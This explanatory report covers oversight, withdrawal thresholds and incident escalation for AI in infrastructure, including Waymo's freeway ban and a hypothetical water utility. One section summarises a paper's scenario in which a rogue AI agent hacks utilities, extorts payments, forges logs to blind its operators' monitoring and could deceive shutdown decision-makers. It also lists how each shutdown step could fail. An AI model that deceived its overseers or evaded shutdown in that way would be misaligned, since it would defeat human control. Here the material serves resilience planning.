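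By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and sent the settings it chose to the site. Google listed eight safeguards. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Software checked the remaining actions against the staff's limits, and then the site's own control system checked them again. Google also monitored the AI continuously, kept it in constant communication with the site, and switched to a neutral state if the AI broke a limit. Conventional rules were the backup, transfers to them were smooth, and staff could override the AI at any time.

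When Google first gave the AI control, it also narrowed the range of settings the AI could choose. It accepted smaller savings and planned to widen the range later. A water company could do the same. The change from advice to action is the riskiest moment, and tighter limits reduce the harm a mistake can do while there is still little evidence.

The energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below its previous level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. These are Google's own figures, and they compare the AI with past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may explain part of the difference. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the safeguards were triggered, which would be the most useful number for a company deciding whether to do the same.

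### California's stages for driverless cars

Waymo's taxis are a more recent and much larger example of staged authority, in which the regulator decides when a company may move to the next stage. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to carry paying passengers. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

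The regulator approves where a company can operate as well as the stages of deployment. In November 2025 it let Waymo operate across much more of California, but CBS News reported that service in San Diego still needed approval from the state's utilities commission.

By the rule of three, a system that drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash could still average one every 16,700 miles. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At one injury crash every 16,700 miles, it would have had about 3,700. The 50,000-mile requirement can therefore screen out a bad system but can't establish that a system is safe, so the regulator also needs the power to withdraw permission later.

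### The freeway restriction

California used that power in November 2026. The US road safety regulator had already counted 13 cases in April and May in which Waymo cars entered construction zones. In June, Waymo recalled thousands of cars for a software fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Around the same time, another car appeared to try to get past a highway patrol vehicle holding back traffic.

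On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. The DMV said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective action in May (KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026)). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept its cars running on city streets. It said the California incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

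Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in 2023, the DMV instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The new rules let the DMV limit the number of cars, the area, the type of road, the hours or the weather. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists, which in effect returns it to the first stage there. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its corrections work.

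Waymo's overall safety record appears much better than these incidents suggest. The company's own research has repeatedly found that its cars cause far fewer crashes than people do, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. According to the California State Assembly paper, the federal regulator had received reports of 218 injury crashes, seven of them serious, and two deaths since 2021 across all driverless-car companies.

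A system can have a good average safety record and still be dangerous in certain conditions. Suppose a company's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on most roads but ten times as many in construction zones, which made up 0.1% of miles. Overall, they would still have 81% fewer. A good average is therefore weak grounds for leaving Waymo's cars on freeways, though it does argue against banning them from every road.

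Withdrawal could also lead to more passenger injuries, because some passengers will travel by freeway with human drivers instead, and Waymo's cars may be safer than people there too. But construction workers would bear much of the risk of keeping the cars on freeways, and they didn't choose to take a driverless taxi. On balance, the restriction looks reasonable because it removed the AI's authority only where a fault had returned after a fix.

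### When the AI loses authority

The invented company can't wait for a dangerous error before it acts, so it watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. A typical site has one error every 40 days, so the company would need to count errors for many months to notice that the rate had doubled. The AI's demand forecasts are a better measure of drift, because the company can compare each one with actual demand an hour later.

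*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a plan for guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests monitoring for conditions outside "verified regions of validity". For a pump scheduler, these regions are the ranges of demand, weather and equipment in which the company has tested it. The plan also suggests that AI should degrade gracefully and alert its supervisors.

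The company has four withdrawal rules for pump scheduling.

| Warning sign | Automatic response | Who may restore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A site's average forecast error over three days is twice what it was in the trial | The site returns to conventional control | Duty engineer and shift supervisor |
| Demand stays outside its tested range for more than a day | The site returns to conventional control | Duty engineer and shift supervisor |
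| Three sites in one district trigger either rule on the same day | The whole district returns to conventional control | Head of network operations and head of engineering |
| A dangerous error recurs after a fix | The AI runs unseen at every site | Chief operating officer and head of engineering |

Automatic withdrawal switches control of the pumps straight to the float switches, which can run them indefinitely. Dropping the AI back one or two stages, so that it needs approval again, might be gentler but could overload the reviewers. Doing this for one district would add 240 reviews a day and bring their workload to 36 of their 48 available hours. Doing it for two would bring it to 60 hours.

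Before restoring the AI's authority, the people responsible must identify the cause of the fault and test the AI under the conditions that exposed it. An improved measure is never enough on its own, because a forecast might recover only because the weather changed, and the fault would return with the next cold spell. The supplier can propose a fix but has no vote on whether to restore authority. The exception is a radio fault, which is not evidence against the AI, so the control-room operator can restore the AI's authority once the link works.

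These rules will sometimes withdraw authority from an AI that is working properly. If conventional control costs an extra $30 per site per hour, a false alarm in one district costs $7,200 a day. The company accepts that cost but records each false alarm, because managers who see many of them will be tempted to loosen the thresholds.

### Rules that stop working at a larger size

Rules that suit a pilot deployment can fail as the system grows, even if the AI stays equally accurate. Waymo's requirement that cars confirm dark traffic signals dated from early in its deployment. The invented company's two reviewers would face a similar problem if the company took over neighbouring networks and kept its 4% referral rate.

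| Sites | Referrals an hour | Average wait for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | Under 1 second |
| 120 | 5 | 24 seconds |
| 240 | 10 | 2 minutes |
| 400 | 17 | 14 minutes |
| 480 | 20 | Grows without limit |

When deployment grows from 120 to 400 sites, referrals slightly more than triple, but the average wait becomes 34 times as long. The company's time test allows only six minutes for a reviewer to finish an earlier case, so actions that passed at 120 sites could fail at 400.

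The effect of a fixed limit also changes as the deployment grows. The company stops the AI if it sends the same command to 40 sites within ten minutes. This limit can never trigger in a ten-site pilot. At 120 sites, it catches an error that has reached a third of the network, and at 480 it would probably stop the AI on many normal nights.

The company therefore reviews its thresholds, staffing and fallbacks at 10, 30, 60 and 120 sites, and each time the network doubles after that. At each review, it approves the rules for the next size, because if it waited until the network reached 480 sites, the queue would already be out of control. The AI can't start work at the next group of sites until the head of network operations and the head of engineering have signed the review.

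Regulators' rules can fall behind in the same way. California's 2018 regulations required companies to report crashes and disengagements (when the self-driving system switches off) only for cars with a testing permit. Companies therefore no longer had to report either once they began carrying the public, although they kept reporting crashes. The DMV learned about cars stuck in traffic from social media and the news. Since April 2026, companies have had to report such cars at every stage, including how long each one was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once.

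## Escalate to suppliers, regulators and emergency services

The hypothetical water company wants to tell outsiders about its AI's failures itself, while they still have time to act. It doesn't want its regulator to learn about them from the news, as California's regulator did with stalled cars.

### What each outside contact can do

| Contact | What it can do | What it can't do | What the company arranges beforehand |
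|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Say whether other customers have the same fault; halt or reverse an update | Keep the water flowing | An emergency number with someone on duty at all hours |
| Neighbouring networks | Lend water or power; stop the same AI at their own sites | Help much if they have the same fault | Direct lines between control rooms and a list of shared suppliers |
| Sector regulator | Coordinate companies and decide which service rules to relax | Repair equipment | Agreement on what to report and to whom |
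| Cyber agency | Compare incidents across sectors, warn others and help investigate an attack | Judge whether a pump schedule is safe | A secure way to send logs |
| Emergency services | Bring water tankers, protect hospitals and plan for dry hydrants | Diagnose the AI | Plain wording for a loss of pressure and a map of affected areas |

The company should test its supplier's emergency number before an emergency. During San Francisco's blackout, a dispatcher trying to get a Waymo car moved out of a fire crew's way was still on hold after ten minutes, according to SFMTA. The invented company calls its supplier's number once a month, at a random hour, and records how long it takes to reach someone who can halt an update.

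A cyber agency's main advantage is that it hears from many companies. As CISA's Chris Butera put it, "one organization's detection is another's protection" (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). But in September 2026 CISA was still trying to fill hundreds of vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*), so a company should not count on the agency's help in the first few hours.

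### The order of calls in one incident

Suppose the supplier updates its AI pump scheduler in November. The new version passes the company's tests and a trial in one district, but it misreads the winter electricity prices that begin on 1 December. That night it treats every hour as expensive and leaves the pumps off. The company's limit on sending one command to 40 sites doesn't trigger, because the scheduler is sending hardly any commands.

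At 5 a.m., low-level alarms sound at 30 reservoirs within ten minutes. The control-room operator stops the AI scheduler at every site, and float switches start the pumps. Three hilltop reservoirs will still run out at about 6:30, because customers will soon be using water faster than their pumps can deliver it. Two neighbouring companies use the same scheduler.

To decide whom to call first, the company works out the latest useful time for each call:

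latest useful call = time before harm − time the contact needs to act

| Contact | Harm it could prevent | Time before harm | Time it needs | Call within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire service and hospitals | Taps and hydrants run dry before tankers arrive | 90 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Neighbouring water companies | Their reservoirs run low too | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
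| Supplier | More customers receive the update at 8 a.m. | 180 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |

Most engineers would probably call the supplier first, because the supplier knows the software. If that call took 53 minutes, as one San Francisco dispatcher's call to Waymo's hotline did, the tankers would arrive 23 minutes after the reservoirs ran out. Someone outside the control room should make the calls, so the operators can concentrate on the pumps.

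By calling the neighbours, the company also learns whether its own emergency plan will work. It normally buys extra water from one of them through a connecting pipe, but that neighbour may need the water itself if it has the same fault.

The company contacts the cyber agency next, because nobody can tell at 5 a.m. whether the bad update was an accident or sabotage. It saves a copy of the faulty version and its logs before reinstalling anything. It phones the regulator the same morning, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

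### Failures that no single company can see

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The update was not an AI model, but a mistake by one supplier could spread in the same way through an AI system that many operators share.

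A fault less obvious than a crash may look like bad luck to each company that has it. Suppose 20 similar water companies use the same scheduler, and each notices an average of three wrong decisions a day until a bad update raises that to five. Each company would see five or more on about 18% of ordinary days anyway, so it has little reason to blame the update. But across all 20 companies, the average daily total rises from 60 to 100. If the errors were independent, a total that high would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 years.

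Only someone with figures from all 20 companies can make that comparison. The invented company therefore sends its supplier a daily error count and expects warnings in return.

Thapa and colleagues point out that shared models and software can spread failures along routes that don't appear on maps of physical connections. In their hypothetical example, an attacker tampers with documents that a power company's AI assistant uses. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, while the company and its supplier are unsure who should investigate.

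Buying from two suppliers may not help if both build on the same model. An AI bill of materials, which lists the models, data and software inside a product, would show whether they do. It would need to include each model's version, because two products may share a model but receive its updates months apart.

Suppliers should have to warn their customers about a fault even if they don't yet know the cause. The invented company asks for a warning within an hour of two customers reporting the same fault, or of the supplier finding a serious fault itself. The warning must state the affected version, the symptoms, how to check for them and whether the previous version is safe. It gives the number of affected customers but not their names.

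Early warnings will sometimes be wrong. If conventional control costs an extra $30 per site per hour, suspending the AI at all 120 sites for four hours costs $14,400. A genuine warning that prevented bad schedules at 40 sites would save $20,000 per site, or $800,000. On cost alone, the company could accept more than 50 false warnings for every genuine one, although its staff would probably stop taking them seriously well before that.

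Suppliers can also limit the damage by updating a few customers at a time. That wouldn't have caught the winter-price fault, which stayed hidden until the same date everywhere. Keeping neighbouring companies on different versions would have helped more, because one could then have supplied water to the other. The main drawback is that an older version may contain a security flaw that the new one fixes.

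### Reporting duties and deadlines

Three laws set or will set deadlines for reporting such incidents. NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services, including drinking water. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI. The third law is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA).

| Law | Who reports | When the clock starts | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
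|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | The infrastructure company, to its national cyber response team or authority | When it becomes aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | Yes, through national laws |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The AI's provider, to the national market surveillance authority | When the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Probably not for infrastructure AI |
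| CIRCIA | A covered company, to CISA | When it reasonably believes a qualifying incident has occurred, or when it pays a ransom | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a ransom payment | No |

EU countries had to apply NIS2 from October 2024, though many passed their national laws late.

The start date of Article 73 is less clear. The European Commission's *AI Act* page on its draft reporting guidance gives August 2026, but that page predates the July 2026 amendments. Those amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 applies only to high-risk AI, so it probably won't affect infrastructure suppliers in practice until then. A supplier with European customers should check this with the national authority.

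The amendments may also change who receives the report. The EU's AI Office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the same provider developed, and it will receive some serious-incident reports (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Once the high-risk rules apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 10 November, Mascellino reported. Major US rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so even a rule published on 11 November would not have been binding by early December. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The law firm Wiley says in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the draft final text isn't public,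 so companies don't yet know exactly who or what it will cover.

A faulty update might count as an incident under only some of the three laws. NIS2 covers events that compromise a service delivered through computer systems, even if there was no attack. The AI Act's two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is serious and irreversible, and three reservoirs that ran dry for a few hours might not qualify. US law defines a cyber incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", which may exclude an honest mistake by an authorised supplier. CIRCIA could therefore exclude faulty updates, even though they are the incident most likely to hit several utilities at once.

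If the invented company were in the EU and became aware of the incident at 5 a.m. on 1 December, its NIS2 early warning would be due by 5 a.m. on 2 December and its fuller notification by 5 a.m. on 4 December. The authority should respond to the early warning within 24 hours if possible. If it used all the time allowed, the company might wait two days for advice, while some of its reservoirs last only 90 minutes. These laws help authorities learn from incidents and warn others later, but the company would still need to make the phone calls.

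### Whether the government could cut an AI's power

An infrastructure company may also face an AI that it neither bought nor controls. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues at Brown University conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully stop such a system by cutting its electricity.

Their scenario involves a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. A mid-sized firm licenses an advanced AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent in a data centre that leases space to other companies. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring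 shows nothing wrong.

Cutting grid power is the last of six responses that Colgan and colleagues describe.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
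| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the data centre | Data-centre company | The company refuses, can't be reached or has itself been compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough to keep the AI online |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI runs abroad |

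A capable AI could cause several of these failures itself, for example by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown. Multiplying the chances of each failure as if they were independent would therefore overstate how reliable a shutdown is.

The paper identifies five reasons a power cut could fail to stop an AI, including the difficulty of finding the hardware, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about the law and about which institutions would act. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July the government wanted East Coast data centres to switch to backup generators so that residents could run their air conditioning. If a site had fuel for 48 hours, an order to cut its grid power on Monday at noon might not stop the AI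 until Wednesday.

If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is a court order, with cutting off grid power as a weak backstop. They consider current policy proposals inadequate because they focus on who should decide to stop an AI and include too little about how to carry out that decision.

US lawmakers said in July 2026 that they would introduce a bill to let the government trigger an emergency shutdown of harmful AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026). Such a law could settle who has authority, but officials would still have to find the hardware and deal with its generators. Suppliers are working on their own controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures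 for severe issues". In the Brown scenario, however, the developer can't shut down the adapted agent.

The Brown paper seems to have drawn no published reply. A critic could object that officials in a real emergency would act first and argue about the law afterwards. Colgan and colleagues accept that this would happen if civilisation were threatened, so they chose a less extreme case in which legal doubts would still cause delay. They also acknowledge that cutting power would probably fail against an AI that could copy itself elsewhere before officials could act. A power cut might also stop another utility's software, because the data centre has other tenants.

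A water company shouldn't plan on the government switching off an attacker. Without a court order, it can cancel the credentials it knows about, disconnect its OT network from external networks and run on conventional controls.

### Proposed remedies

SFMTA wants driverless taxi companies to hold joint exercises, consult local emergency services on a draft of their plan, and expand the plan as the fleet grows. Companies would also have to tell local authorities, on request, how many cars stopped, where and for how long. The agency wants these duties to be mandatory because, in its experience, companies cooperate most when they are waiting for a permit.

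The plan should grow with the fleet because a larger fleet can place a greater burden on emergency services. San Francisco's dispatchers spent 156 minutes on calls to Waymo over about five hours. If call time rose in proportion, a fleet three times as large would take up 468 minutes, more than one dispatcher's whole time over the same period. The increase could be larger still, because longer queues keep each caller on hold for longer. The invented company therefore holds an exercise with the fire service at each of its expansion reviews.

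Pendleton and colleagues discuss how AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps run power, water and telecoms, and its data centres need all three. For example, the invented company's pumps might supply cooling water to the data centre that hosts its maintenance agent. If the pumps stopped, the data centre could overheat, and the company would lose the agent just when it needed to organise repairs. The company should look for circular dependencies like this and keep a copy of its maintenance records outside that data centre.

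Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber risks they still struggle with. They want governments and businesses to adopt established resilience practices now, before AI is so embedded that changing course becomes impractical or too expensive. They also argue that current investment in AI can absorb the cost. Kolasky, one of the three, calls in *From Code to Concrete* for "mapping, hardening, and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible". Mapping is probably the best place to start, since a company needs to know who its suppliers are before it can ask them for warnings.

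According to Sheh and Stanley, the planned infrastructure guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will adapt NIST's general framework for AI risk, reconcile definitions used in different fields, help companies explain their requirements to suppliers and promote visibility across the AI supply chain. Common wording would be useful because 20 utilities have more influence if they all ask for the same warning. But NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* page, last updated on 7 April 2026, has a concept note and an invitation to take part, but no draft.

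The OT Cyber Coalition, which represents firms that sell operational technology (OT) security, wants more federal action. Its November 2026 paper, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, makes 18 recommendations after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The coalition wants operational resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security. The firms it represents would benefit from much of the resulting spending.

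Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to designate AI itself as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA leading its cybersecurity work. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. A designation could give utilities a clearer federal contact for a fault in a shared model, but it wouldn't by itself make suppliers warn anyone.

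### Cost, confidentiality and overlapping rules

If one incident requires four reports that take eight hours each, the reports cost $3,200 at $100 an hour, far less than one bad pump schedule costs. Timing is a bigger problem, because the engineer who understands the fault well enough to describe it is also the person most needed to fix it. Short first reports with few required fields would help.

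Companies worry that an incident report could show attackers where they are weak. CISA can protect voluntary reports from disclosure, and in November 2026 infrastructure associations asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of the law on sharing cyber threat information, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026). But secrecy can also keep information from people who need it. Waymo told California's utilities commission where its cars stopped and for how long, but its confidentiality claims kept those details from San Francisco's emergency planners. Regulators could release such details while protecting the design of the cars' software, which local planners need much less.

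**Overlap.** The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies in July 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. It attributed 19 to the energy sector, of which only two require incident reports. Energy companies still complain of duplicate reporting because they must also follow rules written for other sectors or for every sector. Evidence of the burden is limited. GAO's September report summarises one three-hour panel of six industry representatives, none of them from cooperatives or city-owned utilities.

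More rules don't necessarily produce more information. NERC's standard for reporting cyber incidents led to 16 reports in its first four years, and none met the standard's definition of a reportable incident. Companies can already submit those reports on the Energy Department's form, so one form can serve two sets of rules. The US national cyber director has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting CIRCIA around existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)).

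The European Commission has proposed a single EU portal for incident reports. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the proposal would leave the thresholds and deadlines of NIS2 unchanged, so companies would do less paperwork but still have to track each deadline. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry group, asks in *Digital omnibus* (2026) for the portal to cover the AI Act too. Several member states reject a central portal as too complex and a possible risk to national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The security concern is reasonable, because a database of serious weaknesses in Europe's infrastructure would be an attractive target.

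The invented company keeps one timestamped log of each incident rather than waiting for a common form. The log records what people saw and did, and which version of the AI was running. A member of the regulatory team copies the relevant facts into each report, leaving out passwords and detailed site plans. The duty engineer spends ten minutes checking the facts, then returns to work on the pumps.
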